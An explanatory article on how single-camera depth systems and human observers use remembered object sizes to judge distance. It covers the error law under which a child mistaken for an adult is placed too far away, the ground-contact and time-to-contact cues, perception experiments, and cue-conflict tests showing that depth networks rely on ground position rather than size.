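# Remembered object sizes and distance errors in machine vision

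## How does a remembered size turn one image into a distance, and into a wrong one?

Monocular depth estimation is the prediction of distance from a single camera image. Cars and robots use it because a camera is cheap and covers a whole scene at once. But a camera records only the direction light came from, not how far it travelled, so a system needs other information to estimate distance in metres. One source is experience of how large things usually are. A system that treats every pedestrian as 1.7 m tall can calculate how far away a person of that height would have to stand to fill the same part of the image. If the pedestrian is a child, the estimate will be too large by a factor of 1.7 m divided by the child's height.

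An object's *physical size* is its real size in metres, and its *apparent size* is its size in the image, in pixels. A *size prior* is what a model has learned about the usual size of a given kind of object. A system uses the *familiar-size cue* when it infers an object's distance from its apparent size and a size prior, which it can do only after recognising what the object is.

### One image, many scenes

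The standard idealisation of a camera is the pinhole: every ray of light passes through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it. Take an upright object of physical height *H* at distance *Z*, measured straight ahead along the camera's axis. The rays from its top and bottom make a triangle in front of the pinhole and a smaller triangle of the same shape behind it, so height and distance stand in the same ratio on both sides:

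$$\frac{h}{f}=\frac{H}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

Here *h* is the apparent height in pixels and *f* is the focal length, the distance from pinhole to sensor, also in pixels. The focal length is the most important of the camera's *intrinsics*, or internal parameters. With *f* = 1000 pixels, a child 1.2 m tall and 20 m away is 60 pixels high in the image.

The formula depends only on the ratio *H*/*Z*, so a 0.6 m doll at 10 m, a 1.7 m adult at 28.3 m and a 6 m statue at 100 m are all 60 pixels high. Measuring other lengths in the image doesn't help, because the image stays the same if every length in the scene, including distances to the camera, grows by the same factor. In *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) note that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Most of those scenes are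 physically implausible, which makes depth prediction feasible, but the overall scale remains uncertain. Their extreme case is an image that could show either a normal room or a dollhouse.

A depth estimate has two parts. *Structure* is the pattern of relative depths (the wall is twice as far as the chair), and *scale* is the single factor that converts them to metres. *Metric depth* needs both. Eigen and colleagues trained a network whose typical error on indoor photographs was 0.28 in the logarithm of depth. When they replaced each prediction's average log depth with the true average, the error fell to 0.22. So a fair part of the network's error came from getting the overall scale of each image wrong.

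An unknown focal length creates the same ambiguity, because a system cannot distinguish zooming in from moving closer. Enlarging an image *s* times has roughly the effect of moving the camera *s* times closer. Eigen and colleagues relied on this when they enlarged their training pictures *s* times and divided the depths by *s*.

### Distance from size

Turning the pinhole formula round gives the first route to distance:

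$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}$$

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, set out this route and its price, which is that *H* must be known. They worked with KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from a car fitted with cameras and a laser scanner. The route suits such data, since most obstacles there belong to a few classes (cars, trucks, pedestrians) and members of a class have roughly the same size.

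Even a rough idea of an object's size can narrow down its distance. Wu, Ying and Zheng (2018), in *Size to Depth*, point out that a bound on an object's size also bounds its depth. If the 60-pixel figure is a person, and people on a street stand between 1 m and 2 m tall, the distance lies between 16.7 m and 33.3 m. Before the system recognised a person, the distance could have been anything. Wu and colleagues also ran a small test in which ten people guessed the depth of random points in photographs, with a relative error of roughly 21 per cent. Asked for the size of common objects such as desks and chairs, people were off by 8 per cent and answered almost at once. The comparison is imperfect because one task used random points and the other whole objects, but the result fits the idea that size is more natural to remember than depth.

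*Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) explains that *fH*/*h* gives the depth of the object's surface nearest the camera, not of its centre. The difference is negligible for a pedestrian but about 2 m for a 4 m long car seen from behind, even when the assumed height is exactly right.

### The error law

Suppose the system uses an assumed height *Ĥ* where the true height is *H*. It computes *Ẑ* = *fĤ*/*h*, while the image itself obeys *h* = *fH*/*Z*. Put the second into the first, and the focal length and the apparent height both cancel:

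$$\frac{\hat Z}{Z}=\frac{\hat H}{H}$$

The estimated distance divided by the true distance equals the assumed size divided by the true size. For the child, this ratio is 1.7/1.2, or 1.42, so the system places a child who stands 20 m away at 28.3 m. It places unusually small things too far away and unusually large things too near. For example, it places a 1.9 m adult at the same spot at 17.9 m. The relation holds for every camera and distance, provided the system has the right focal length and has measured *h* correctly.

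The error in metres is larger when an object is smaller than assumed than when it is larger by the same factor. If the object is half the assumed size, the system estimates twice the true distance, an error as large as the distance itself, whereas an object twice the assumed size produces an error of only half the distance. A car would also brake too late for the smaller object, because it would estimate the object to be farther away than it is.

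Because the ratio is fixed, the error in metres grows with range. The child's estimated distance is off by 4.2 m at 10 m and by 16.7 m at 40 m. Engineers who build detectors on this formula know the problem. *GUPNet++* (2023), which describes a detector that locates road users from one image, uses the term "error amplification" for the effect of height errors on estimated depth. For a car 1.5 m high, a 10 cm error in height changes the estimated distance by 0.7 m at 10 m and by 4 m at 60 m.

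How bad is this for ordinary pedestrians? Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Perceiving Humans*, asked what would happen if a system took everyone to be of average height. Their error formula is the law above written in metres,

$$e = Z\left|1-\frac{\hat H}{H}\right|$$

and they averaged it over the heights of European adults: 178 cm for men and 165 cm for women, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm in each group. For a pedestrian 20 m away the expected error is about 1 m. They conclude that the ambiguity sets a limit on accuracy but leaves localisation good enough for many applications.

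That seems right for adults. But the child's error at the same distance is 8.3 m, which an average over adults doesn't reflect. Bertoni and colleagues considered younger people only down to age 14, when boys have reached about 90 per cent of their adult height and girls about 95 per cent. A child 1.2 m tall is 70 per cent of the assumed height. The same formula and assumed height can therefore produce a small average error for pedestrians and a very large one for the shortest of them.

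### Familiar size and relative size

The *relative-size cue* also uses apparent size and is easy to confuse with the remembered-size cue. It treats whichever object looks larger as nearer. It needs no recognition or memory, and it ranks objects by distance without giving their distances in metres. According to *Conflicting ordinal and metric depth information interferes with depth matching*, a study of human vision, the cue typically works best when several objects at different distances are in view together.

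Relative size and familiar size give different results when a football and a tennis ball have images of equal size. Relative size gives no reason to place either ball nearer, but familiar size places the football farther away, because a football is larger and must be more distant to produce an image of the same size. *Familiarity with an Object's Size Influences the Perceived Size of Its Image* cites earlier work in which people judged the football to be farther away.

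The child and the adult are a less clear-cut example. A child at 20 m and an adult at 28.3 m both appear 60 pixels high, so relative size doesn't distinguish their distances. Neither does familiar size if the system classes both as "person" and assumes one typical height. Only a system that recognises a *child*, and has a separate size prior for children, would get both distances right. The error thus depends on how finely the system categorises objects as well as on its use of remembered size. Finer categories would still leave errors, such as placing an unusually small child too far away.

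### Distance from the ground

The second route ignores the object's size. A camera sits at height *Y* above a flat road, and an object touches the road at distance *Z*. The point of contact lies *Y* metres below the level of the camera, and the horizon, on a flat road, marks that level in the image. The same similar triangles then apply to the drop from the horizon to the contact point:

$$y-y_h=\frac{fY}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=\frac{fY}{y-y_h}$$

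Here *y* is the image row where the object meets the ground, counted downwards, and *y_h* is the row of the horizon. This is the *ground-contact cue*. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, the child's feet appear 75 pixels below the horizon, so the distance is 1000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m. A cardboard box or an adult on the same spot would also give 20 m.

This route assumes a flat road, a known camera height and a known horizon instead of a known object size. In *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007) trace its errors to the bottom edge of the object, the position of the horizon, and roads that are not flat. The horizon is the least reliable of these, since the camera tilts whenever the car brakes or rides over a bump. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the horizon in ordinary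 KITTI images moves by up to about ten pixels either way, and ten pixels correspond to a tilt of about 0.6 degrees at this focal length. For the child at 20 m, placing the horizon 10 pixels too low leaves a drop of 65 pixels and gives an estimated distance of 23.1 m. Placing it 10 pixels too high gives 17.6 m.

At 20 m, that is much better than 28.3 m. The comparison changes at longer distances because the drop below the horizon shrinks while the ten pixels stay the same.

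| True distance of the child | Drop below the horizon | Ground cue, horizon 10 pixels too high or too low | Size cue, assumed height 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 9.4 m or 10.7 m | 14.2 m |
| 20 m | 75 pixels | 17.6 m or 23.1 m | 28.3 m |
| 40 m | 37.5 pixels | 31.6 m or 54.5 m | 56.7 m |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 42.9 m or 100 m | 85.0 m |

Beyond about 44 m, placing the horizon 10 pixels too low causes a larger distance error than mistaking the child for an adult. For a person of ordinary height, the size cue becomes more accurate than the horizon cue at a much shorter distance, which is a good reason to design or train a system to use size at long range.

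Small departures from a flat road also cause errors. If the child stands on a kerb 15 cm high, the contact point rises in the image and the answer becomes 22.2 m. If a parked car hides the lowest 60 cm of the child and the system mistakes the lowest visible point for the feet, the answer is 33.3 m, a larger error than the size cue gave. The size cue also overestimates the distance if it measures only the visible part of the child, since a smaller *h* means a larger distance. Agreement between the two methods would then be little evidence that either is right.

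The ground route can also depend on a remembered size. Its scale comes from the camera height *Y*, which an installer can measure with a tape when fitting the camera. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) instead finds the horizon from the lane markings and calculates the camera height from a known lane width. That width is a remembered size. If the system assumes 3.5 m and the lane is 3.0 m wide, every distance on the road comes out 17 per cent too large, by the same law that gave the wrong distance for the child.

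### What a second cue does

A system with both estimates can combine them. Errors in both take the form of ratios, so the sensible place to average is in logarithms, where a ratio becomes a difference:

$$\ln \hat Z = w\,\ln \hat Z_{\text{size}} + (1-w)\,\ln \hat Z_{\text{ground}}, \qquad w=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{size}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{size}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{ground}}^2}$$

Each σ is the typical error of one estimate, measured in logarithms, and 1/σ² is that estimate's *precision*. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, no other weighting does better on average. With equal weights and a correct ground cue, the combined distance to the child is the geometric mean of 28.3 m and 20 m, which is 23.8 m. Adding the second cue therefore cuts the error from 42 to 19 per cent. With the misplaced horizon, the combined distance is 25.6 m or 22.4 m, depending on the direction of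 the horizon error.

In practice, the weights would come from experience with ordinary objects, which leads the rule to overestimate a child's distance. The adult heights that Bertoni and colleagues use imply a spread of about 5.6 per cent around the joint average, if men and women are equally common. Suppose the horizon estimate varies with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. At 20 m the ground cue then has a typical error of 6.7 per cent and the size cue gets a weight of 0.59, so the combined estimate puts the child at 24.6 m even when the ground cue happens to be exact. At 40 m the ground cue's typical error has doubled and the size cue's weight is 0.85, which puts the child at 53.8 m. The rule relies heavily on adult height at distances where there would still be time to brake gently, because that is the right weighting for adults.

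Averaging also discards the disagreement between the two estimates. The estimates of the child's distance, 28.3 m and 20 m, differ by 0.35 in natural logarithms, about four times the gap of roughly 0.09 that would be normal with the spreads just given. A system that checked for such gaps could conclude that one of its assumptions had failed for this object, instead of reporting an average that neither cue supports.

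*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to detect when something hides a pedestrian. The detector computes the pedestrian's distance from apparent height, assuming a stature of 1.83 m. It compares this with the distance to the nearest surface inside the pedestrian's outline, as predicted by Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates metric depth. For a pedestrian in plain view, the two distances were 10.5 m and 10.7 m. For one standing partly behind an obstacle, they were 20.8 m and 13.6 m, because the nearest surface belonged to the obstacle. The detector treats such a gap as a sign of occlusion.

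The error law implies that a short person in full view should produce the same kind of gap between the two distance estimates as a half-hidden pedestrian. The score multiplies depth by apparent height, so it is proportional to physical height when a pedestrian is fully visible and the depth estimate is correct. A child of 1.2 m would score 1.2/1.83, or 0.66 of the typical value, which is lower than the half-hidden pedestrian's score of 0.79 of the scene median. So when the cues conflict, some assumption is false, but the conflict alone doesn't identify which one. The child would also score low only if the depth network estimated the child's distance correctly. If the network relied on adult height, the two estimates would agree and both would be wrong.

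### Time to contact

With more than one image there is a quantity that needs no physical size at all. As a camera approaches an object at closing speed *V*, the object's image grows. Differentiating *h* = *fH*/*Z* with respect to time gives a growth rate *ḣ* = *fHV*/*Z*², and dividing the one by the other leaves

$$\frac{h}{\dot h}=\frac{Z}{V}$$

which is the time until the camera reaches the object, if the speed stays the same. The focal length and the physical height have both cancelled. Suppose the car drives towards the standing child at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The child's image is 60 pixels high and grows by 30 pixels per second, so contact is 2 seconds away. The result would be the same for an adult, or for an object the system had never met.

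Early camera-based driver assistance used this. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (2004), Dagan, Mano and colleagues described a warning system that computes time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image, which they call the natural measurements for a vision-based system. A later Mobileye patent, *Forward collision warning trap and pedestrian advanced warning system* (Rosenbaum, Gurman and Stein, 2016), describes a method that does not need to recognise the object. In its example, a car approaches a metal fence, and the image of a patch of the fence grows by 8 per cent in half a second. Time to contact is the interval divided by the fractional growth, 0.5/0.08, or 6.25 seconds. The car's speedometer reads 4.8 m/s, so the fence is 30 m away. The calculation takes its scale from the car's speed and uses no object size.

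The method assumes that the object keeps its physical size, because an image can grow when the object expands as well as when it approaches. The experiments in *Within- and Cross-Modal Distance Information Disambiguate Visual Size-Change Perception* use this ambiguity, with balls that change both their size and their distance. Pedestrians keep their size, so on the road the more serious problem is measuring the growth. At 20 images a second, the outline of the child at 20 m grows by 1.5 pixels from one image to the next. At 60 m it grows by a sixth of a pixel, so the system has to track the outline very precisely or wait for more images. There is no growth to measure in a single image or when nothing moves.

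The protection disappears when a system divides a distance that contains the size error by a speed that does not. If it divides the distance from the familiar-size cue, 28.3 m, by the 10 m/s that the car's own sensors report, it gets 2.8 seconds when the true time is 2. If it had also calculated the closing speed from successive size-based distances, that speed would have been too high by the same factor, 14.2 m/s, and the result would again be 2 seconds. With the mixed calculation, a system set to warn at 2 seconds would warn when the child is 14.1 m away and 1.4 seconds remain. The Mobileye application by Stein and colleagues cites a 1992 Daimler-Benz study, according to which an additional half-second of warning would prevent about sixty per cent of rear-end collisions. That figure gives only a loose idea of what the lost 0.6 seconds could mean here, because it concerns human drivers behind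 other vehicles rather than a braking computer and a child.

According to the same application, collision warning can run on the change of scale, but headway monitoring and adaptive cruise control require the actual distance to the vehicle in front. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) had already worked out how imaging geometry limits how accurately such a cruise control can measure distance and closing speed, and they had driven a test vehicle with it over thousands of miles of highway.

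The 2007 application also describes a way to correct the familiar-size error. An object's width stays the same from image to image, but the errors due to camera tilt vary. The system therefore measures the physical width (or, for a pedestrian, the height) repeatedly, smooths the results, and computes distance as focal length times smoothed size over apparent size. In the child's case, ground-based distances of 17.6 m and 23.1 m imply heights of 1.06 m and 1.38 m, and a run of such readings would settle near 1.2 m. From then on the size formula gives the right distance, because it uses this child's measured height instead of a remembered height for people in general. The method would fail if the horizon were wrong in the same direction in every image, since smoothing removes only errors that vary.

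### Models that learn from examples

In all these calculations, an engineer chose the formula and could look up the assumed size. Models that learn from examples raise harder questions, and two kinds matter here. A *depth network* takes an image and returns a distance for every pixel. Eigen and colleagues trained theirs on images paired with distances from a depth sensor or laser scanner. Van Dijk and de Croon credit them as the first to do this task with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. A *vision-language model*, or VLM, takes images and text and answers in text. When asked how far away the child is, it gives a number in a sentence.

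Neither a depth network nor a VLM has to compute *fH*/*h* or *fY*/(*y* − *y_h*) as a step. Training adjusts a model's internal values until its outputs fit the examples, and the resulting model may behave as if it followed either formula, a mixture of the two, or some other regularity in its training images. A depth network could only have learned a size prior from images and their distances. A VLM has also been trained on text, which includes the usual heights of people, cars and doors, so it could in principle have learned a pedestrian's usual height from text alone.

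## Do people judge distance by familiar size, and do they make the same error?

People also learn from experience how large things usually are, and psychologists have long argued about how much they use this knowledge to judge distance. Observers looking with one eye into a dark room sometimes make errors close to those the error law predicts. The errors are much smaller with solid objects, and some outdoor experiments have found almost no effect at short range. Drivers do misjudge small vehicles, but most of the evidence for this concerns relative size. The claim that drivers mistake children for more distant adults remains a hypothesis.

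### Cards and coins in the dark

The simplest test of the familiar-size cue removes the other cues. The observer looks with one eye into darkness at a playing card that is larger or smaller than a real one. William Ittelson's *Size as a Cue to Distance* (1951) is an early example, and *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* (Maltz, Stubbs and colleagues, 2021) reviews the studies that followed. Suppose a card is twice the normal size, 13 cm wide, and hangs 372 cm away. Its image is as large as that of an ordinary 6.5 cm card at 186 cm, and observers typically report an ordinary card at about that distance, which is the full error that the error law predicts. Some studies found no such effect, particularly when the object looked so unrealistic that people had little reason to think it was real.

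Coins allow a cleaner test, because images of different coins can be the same size and differ only in what people know about the coins. Gogel and Mertens (1966), in *Problems in Depth Perception*, describe a 1963 experiment in which William Epstein showed photographs of a dime, a quarter or a half-dollar to three groups of 15 people. Every photograph was 135 cm away and had the same visual angle. A half-dollar is about 1.7 times as wide as a dime, so a person relying on familiar size should judge it to be about 1.7 times as far away. The average judgements were roughly what familiar size predicts.

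Gogel and Mertens doubted that this settled the question. Epstein's observers had used other visible objects to indicate distance, so they could have judged the coin's position relative to those objects rather than its distance from themselves. Epstein repeated the experiment without the visible objects and got similar results, but his observers had first practised on copper discs about the size of the coins. Gogel and Mertens thought the practice could also have served as a comparison. In their view, only the first object a person sees in the dark gives a fair test. Gogel had run such a test in 1957 with a seven of spades, measuring judged distance by what people said and how they threw darts. On a first look, the average judged distance did not differ between cards with larger and smaller images.

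In the 1966 experiment, 60 men sat in darkness for ten minutes, looked at a blank lit surface for 30 seconds, and then used one eye to view a ten of clubs. The card was an image on a screen 400 cm away. It looked as large as a normal card would at 45, 85 or 174 cm, and a different group of 20 men saw each size first. Each man estimated the distance aloud and set two unseen posts as far apart as the card looked wide. He then judged the distance of the other two sizes.

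| Distance of a normal card with the same image | Average estimate, first card seen | First card, without four outlying answers | Second card | Third card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 125 cm | 54 cm | 32 cm | 45 cm |
| 85 cm | 116 cm | 90 cm | 84 cm | 108 cm |
| 174 cm | 116 cm | 107 cm | 263 cm | 194 cm |

The averages increase with the simulated distance on the second and third cards but not on the first. Gogel and Mertens attribute this to relative size working across time, meaning that a card looks farther away than the previous one if its image is smaller.

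The first column is flat largely because four men saw the card as both large and distant. Without them, the estimates double from the nearest card to the farthest, while the simulated distance nearly quadruples. Gogel and Mertens also divided each man's estimated distance by the width he had set. If people had seen a normal card at the right distance, these ratios would have been 7.8, 14.8 and 30.4. The averages were 8.2, 16.6 and 17.6, which fit for the two larger images but not for the smallest. The FAA, the US aviation authority that published the report, says in its summary that the cue seemed to work at about three feet or less but not at about six.

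A follow-up, the FAA's *Perceived Depth Between Familiar Objects*, used pairs of household objects, including a door key and a tube of toothpaste. Average estimates were again close to the simulated distances up to about three feet, and errors grew beyond that.

### Seen or worked out?

Even if familiar size changes the distance people report, it may not change the distance they see. Suppose a playing card in the dark appears to be 1 m away and half its normal width. The observer knows that playing cards aren't that small and that things look smaller from farther away, so they conclude that the card must be about 2 m away. Their answer reflects familiar size, although the card still looks 1 m away.

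Gogel argued for this account in *The Effect of Object Familiarity on the Perception of Size and Distance*. In its two experiments, the size people reported depended on the size of the image as well as the object's familiar size. If they had seen every object at its normal size, the image size would have made no difference. He concluded that people see a familiar object as "off-sized" and partly infer its distance from that.

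One way around the problem is to measure perceived distance without asking for it. When a person's head moves sideways, an object that looks nearer or farther than it is should seem to shift, and the amount of shift indicates the distance the person sees. Gogel used this method in the 1970s. Chengalasetty, Darefsky and Yonas (2024) returned to the question and describe both the type of process involved and the effectiveness of familiar size as a cue as still controversial.

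An effect of familiar size that depends on reasoning might be weaker in fast actions than in spoken estimates, which could matter for driving. But Maltz and colleagues cite work in which familiar size affected how people reached for and grasped objects in view.

### Dice the size of Rubik's cubes

Maltz and colleagues tested solid objects, making dice and Rubik's cubes in two sizes, 1.6 cm (normal for a die) and 5.7 cm (normal for a Rubik's cube). Thirty-two people saw them one at a time, 25 or 91 cm away, apparently floating in a black tunnel. Participants looked either with both eyes or with one eye through a 1 mm pinhole, which removes most of the information that comes from aiming and focusing the eyes. They then showed the distance by holding their index fingers apart, without seeing their hands.

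People judged Rubik's cubes to be farther away than dice of the same physical size at the same distance, whether they used one eye or both. The error law predicts a difference in this direction, but a much larger one. Through the pinhole, people judged the oversized die at 91 cm to be 39 cm away. If they had taken it for a normal die, they would have judged it to be 25.5 cm away.

Much of the shortfall from 91 cm had nothing to do with familiarity. The largest difference between die and cube in any condition was about 15 cm, so people must have judged a normal Rubik's cube in the same place to be at most about 54 cm away. That is 1.4 times the distance they gave for the die. The normal sizes of the two objects differ by a factor of 3.6, so familiar size gets a weight of at most about a quarter on the logarithmic scale used earlier for combining cues.

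Maltz and colleagues suggest that solid objects produce smaller effects than flat pictures because the objects themselves provide some information about their distance. A nearby cube shows stronger perspective along its edges than a distant one.

This result comes from only two objects, and the die was also brighter and higher in contrast than the cube. *Familiar size affects perception differently in virtual reality and the real world* again found that people judged Rubik's cubes to be farther away than dice, both in virtual reality and in the real world, and with one eye or two. That confirms the result but doesn't answer these objections, because the objects were the same. Better evidence against them comes from a further virtual-reality project, mentioned by Maltz and colleagues, in which familiar size also affected judgements of sports balls.

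### Two eyes, a visible ground and movement

Maltz and colleagues found that using both eyes reduced the influence of familiar size on judgements of physical size, but did not significantly reduce its influence on judgements of distance. With 32 people, the study could have missed a modest reduction. Still, the objects were less than a metre away, where the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight is most informative. That angle changes very little at the distances where a driver has to notice a pedestrian.

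Surroundings seem to help more. Several groups of researchers built normal, oversized and undersized wooden chairs and placed them on a football field, on a rooftop, on a dirt road and in a park. People looked at each chair with both eyes and could see its surroundings, including the ground. At less than 7 m, familiar size had a negligible effect, and people could tell that an oversized chair was oversized. Beyond 7 m, familiar size began to affect their judgements in some of the studies. According to Maltz and colleagues, it may have helped even at short range, because people could compare the chair with nearby things of known size, such as blades of grass.

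These experiments tested judgements of size, and the results may not apply to distance. *The influence of eye level and the horizon* cites work in which familiar objects in a scene improved people's judgements of size but not of distance.

Movement should help too. Moving the head gives depth information, which is why the laboratory experiments kept the observer's head still. The growth of an approaching object's image also gives its time to contact, but people don't rely on this growth as much as they could.

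### The size-arrival effect

The psychologist Patricia DeLucia showed people computer simulations of a small, near object and a large, distant one, both approaching. The small object would have arrived first, but people said the large one would, as she explained in Claims Journal's *Vehicle/Motorcycle Accident Link to Brain Miscalculation* (2013). This tendency to judge that larger objects will arrive sooner is called the *size-arrival effect*. It also appears in people's actions. In a task described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash! Collisions in the Mind’s Eye*, people jumped earlier to avoid a collision when the object was large.

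DeLucia attributes the effect to relative size. Familiar size can't explain it in these simulations, because the approaching objects were plain spheres, which have no usual size.

The effect matters most for motorcycles. In simulated intersections, people misjudged them more often than cars or vans. *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect* (Petzoldt, Hoang-Sen Ngoc and Bogda) notes that road users accept smaller gaps when crossing in front of smaller vehicles. *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles* (Gould, 2013) reports that people are less accurate at judging when smaller vehicles will arrive, and cites figures showing that 75 per cent of motorcycle accidents happen at junctions, compared with 61 per cent of car accidents.

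Not all of this is evidence for the familiar-size error. A driver who recognises a motorcycle and knows roughly how wide motorcycles are should get its distance about right from familiar size. Drivers misjudge the distance when they ignore that knowledge and treat a small image as a distant vehicle.

*Illusory size-speed bias* (2013) discusses collisions with trains and long-haul trucks in New Zealand, and starts from the finding that large objects seem to move more slowly than they do. This illusion would make a driver at a level crossing expect the train later than it arrives, whereas the size-arrival effect would make the driver expect it sooner. Accident counts for large and small vehicles therefore can't show by themselves which illusion affects drivers.

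Small cars are more likely than motorcycles to produce the familiar-size error. A driver who assumes a small car is of ordinary size will judge it to be farther ahead than it is and may follow it too closely. But relative size predicts the same mistake, so a high rate of rear-end collisions among small cars wouldn't show which cue drivers were using.

The same problem affects an everyday example, the convex passenger-side mirror. These mirrors shrink the image of a car behind, and Access Magazine explains the warning printed on them by people's experience of how the apparent size of familiar objects changes with distance. A mirror that shrank the image to 70 per cent would make the car look 1.4 times as far away to someone relying entirely on familiar size. Comparing the image with the larger one in a flat mirror would also make the car look farther away.

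### Children taken for distant adults

The hypothesis closest to the child example in the previous section comes from road-safety research. Children crossing roads have a far higher accident rate than adults, and the usual explanation is that they judge traffic badly. Stewart examined the alternative that drivers misjudge how soon they will reach a child in *Driver perceptual error and child pedestrian accidents* (1989).

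Stewart, Lishman and Cudworth developed this idea in *An alternative source of time-to-collision* (1993). They argue that when a collision is still several seconds off, the growth of the image isn't enough to judge the time left, and drivers also have to judge distance and speed. A driver who assumes too large a size for a child but judges speed correctly overestimates the time left, as in the earlier example where 2 seconds came out as 2.8.

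Stewart and colleagues suggest that such errors may cause over half of child pedestrian casualties in Britain. Simulation tests and a comparison with accident statistics gave the hypothesis some support, but neither can show what a driver saw before a particular crash.

There is also good evidence for the usual explanation, that children judge traffic poorly. Travelwest's *Visual looming & child pedestrian safety* summarises a study in which children could not reliably detect a vehicle approaching at more than about 25 mph (40 km/h). Parked cars also hide children more easily than adults. All of these causes would raise child casualties, and they can operate in the same crash, so the total can't show how much each contributes. The driver-error hypothesis, unlike the usual explanation, predicts that height affects risk separately from age, so short adults should be at greater risk than tall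 adults who cross the same roads in the same way.

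## Do depth-estimation networks use object size at all?

The 2017 and 2018 depth networks trained on driving footage made almost no use of object size. In their 2019 study, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into road images and shrank them. Four networks still estimated the same distance as long as the wheels stayed at the same spot in the image. A later network trained on footage from many cameras seems to use size a little. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the depth models of 2025 and 2026.

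The 2019 result contradicted a common assumption, noted by Mortimer (2023) in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, that depth networks, like human vision, use cues such as the apparent size of a known object. The assumption was reasonable for networks trained on KITTI, where most obstacles come in standard sizes. Van Dijk and de Croon also cite an experiment in which people judged the distance to cubes of different sizes. Apparent size influenced people's answers even though they did not know the cubes' true size and had other cues, including each cube's height in the view.

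### Cars pasted into road images

Van Dijk and de Croon list eight distance cues that a single picture can contain, including shading, blur and converging lines. They expected only apparent size and position in the image to matter for obstacles in KITTI. For example, the images are too coarse for fine texture or blur to help much, and the distances are too short for haze.

In an ordinary road image, a car's size and vertical position agree as cues to its distance, because a car that drives away gets smaller while its wheels move up towards the horizon. A network could score well on such images using either cue alone. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore used a *cue conflict*, an image altered so that two cues indicate different distances.

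They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and recorded where each had stood relative to the camera. They then pasted each one into another image with a free space in the same place, such as an empty lane to the left. To simulate a distance *Z′* instead of the original *Z*, they shrank the object by *Z*/*Z′* and moved its contact point towards the horizon by the same factor:

$$s=\frac{Z}{Z'}, \qquad y'=y_h+(y-y_h)\frac{Z}{Z'}$$

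The ratio *Z′*/*Z* ran from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The object moved and shrank in one set of images, moved without shrinking in a second, and shrank without its contact point moving in a third.

With the camera of the earlier examples (focal length 1000 pixels, 1.5 m above the road), a car 1.5 m high and 10 m away is 150 pixels high in the image, and its wheels are 150 pixels below the horizon. At 30 m, both figures should be 50 pixels. In the position-only image, the wheels move to 50 pixels below the horizon but the car is still 150 pixels high, as a car 4.5 m high would be at 30 m. In the size-only image, the car shrinks to 50 pixels high but its wheels stay 150 pixels below the horizon, as they would for a car 0.5 m high at 10 m.

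The four networks were trained on different kinds of data. MonoDepth was trained on stereo pairs, which are images taken by two cameras side by side. It predicts each pixel's *disparity*, the sideways shift between the two images, which is larger for nearer things. SfMLearner and LKVOLearner were trained on video, and Semodepth on laser distances and stereo pairs. For each pasted car, van Dijk and de Croon averaged the estimated depth over a flat part of its front or rear, so that the car's estimated length would not affect the result.

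| What changed, at a ratio of 3 | Distance according to size | Distance according to contact point | What the networks estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 3 times | 3 times | Close to correct, except that LKVOLearner's estimates were too far |
| Position only | Unchanged | 3 times | Roughly correct: slightly too far in three networks, slightly too near in Semodepth |
| Size only | 3 times | Unchanged | Unchanged in all four |

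The important result is in the size-only row, where none of the networks' distance estimates changed. If the networks had given familiar size even a quarter of the weight, which was the upper limit for people looking at dice and Rubik's cubes in the previous section, they would have placed the smallest cars about 1.3 times as far away.

MonoDepth's estimates varied more in the position-only images than in the images where both cues changed, so removing the normal change in size did have some effect. But the effect doesn't seem to come from the familiar-size cue. A car that stays the same size should seem to stay at the same distance, which would make the estimates nearer. Three of the four networks erred toward greater distances instead. Only Semodepth's error is consistent with partial use of size, but it too ignored size in the size-only images.

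An unchanged distance estimate is also correct if the object really is small. A network that behaves this way would place a child and an adult standing on the same spot at the same distance, avoiding the error that the report began with. This is an extrapolation, because most of the pasted objects were cars. The network would still make all the errors that come from relying on the ground-contact cue.

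### Tilting the camera

Van Dijk and de Croon also tested whether the networks locate the horizon in each image or use a fixed position for it. They fitted a line to the road surface in MonoDepth's output and extended it to infinite distance to find the horizon implied by the depth map. In ordinary KITTI images, when the true horizon moved 10 pixels, the horizon in the depth map moved only 6 on average, with a moderate correlation of 0.50.

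The true horizon moves little in those images, so the researchers also simulated larger tilts. They cropped a strip 300 pixels high from each image, centred up to 30 pixels above or below the image's centre, which corresponds to tilting the camera by 2 to 3 degrees. All four networks detected the shift but underestimated it. An earlier version of the study, which covers only MonoDepth, reports that the network registered 71 per cent of the true shift.

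The estimated disparity of obstacles also changed with the tilt. Moving the strip up or down changes an obstacle's row in the image but not its distance from the horizon, so the networks must have relied partly on the row. If the same shortfall applied to the child at 20 m, a 30-pixel shift would leave about 9 pixels unaccounted for, and the estimate would be 17.9 m or 22.7 m, depending on the direction of the shift.

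Van Dijk and de Croon also simulated camera roll by cropping regions tilted by up to 10 degrees, then measured the slope of the road in the depth maps. For all four networks, the slope again changed in the right direction but by too little. When the camera is rolled, an object's vertical position in the image depends partly on how far left or right it stands, so underestimating the roll also leads to errors in distance.

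### A fridge in the road

A network that uses only the point where an object touches the ground shouldn't need to recognize the object to estimate its distance. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog into road images. MonoDepth didn't reliably detect either, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. For a car that has to brake, missing an object is arguably worse than misjudging its distance.

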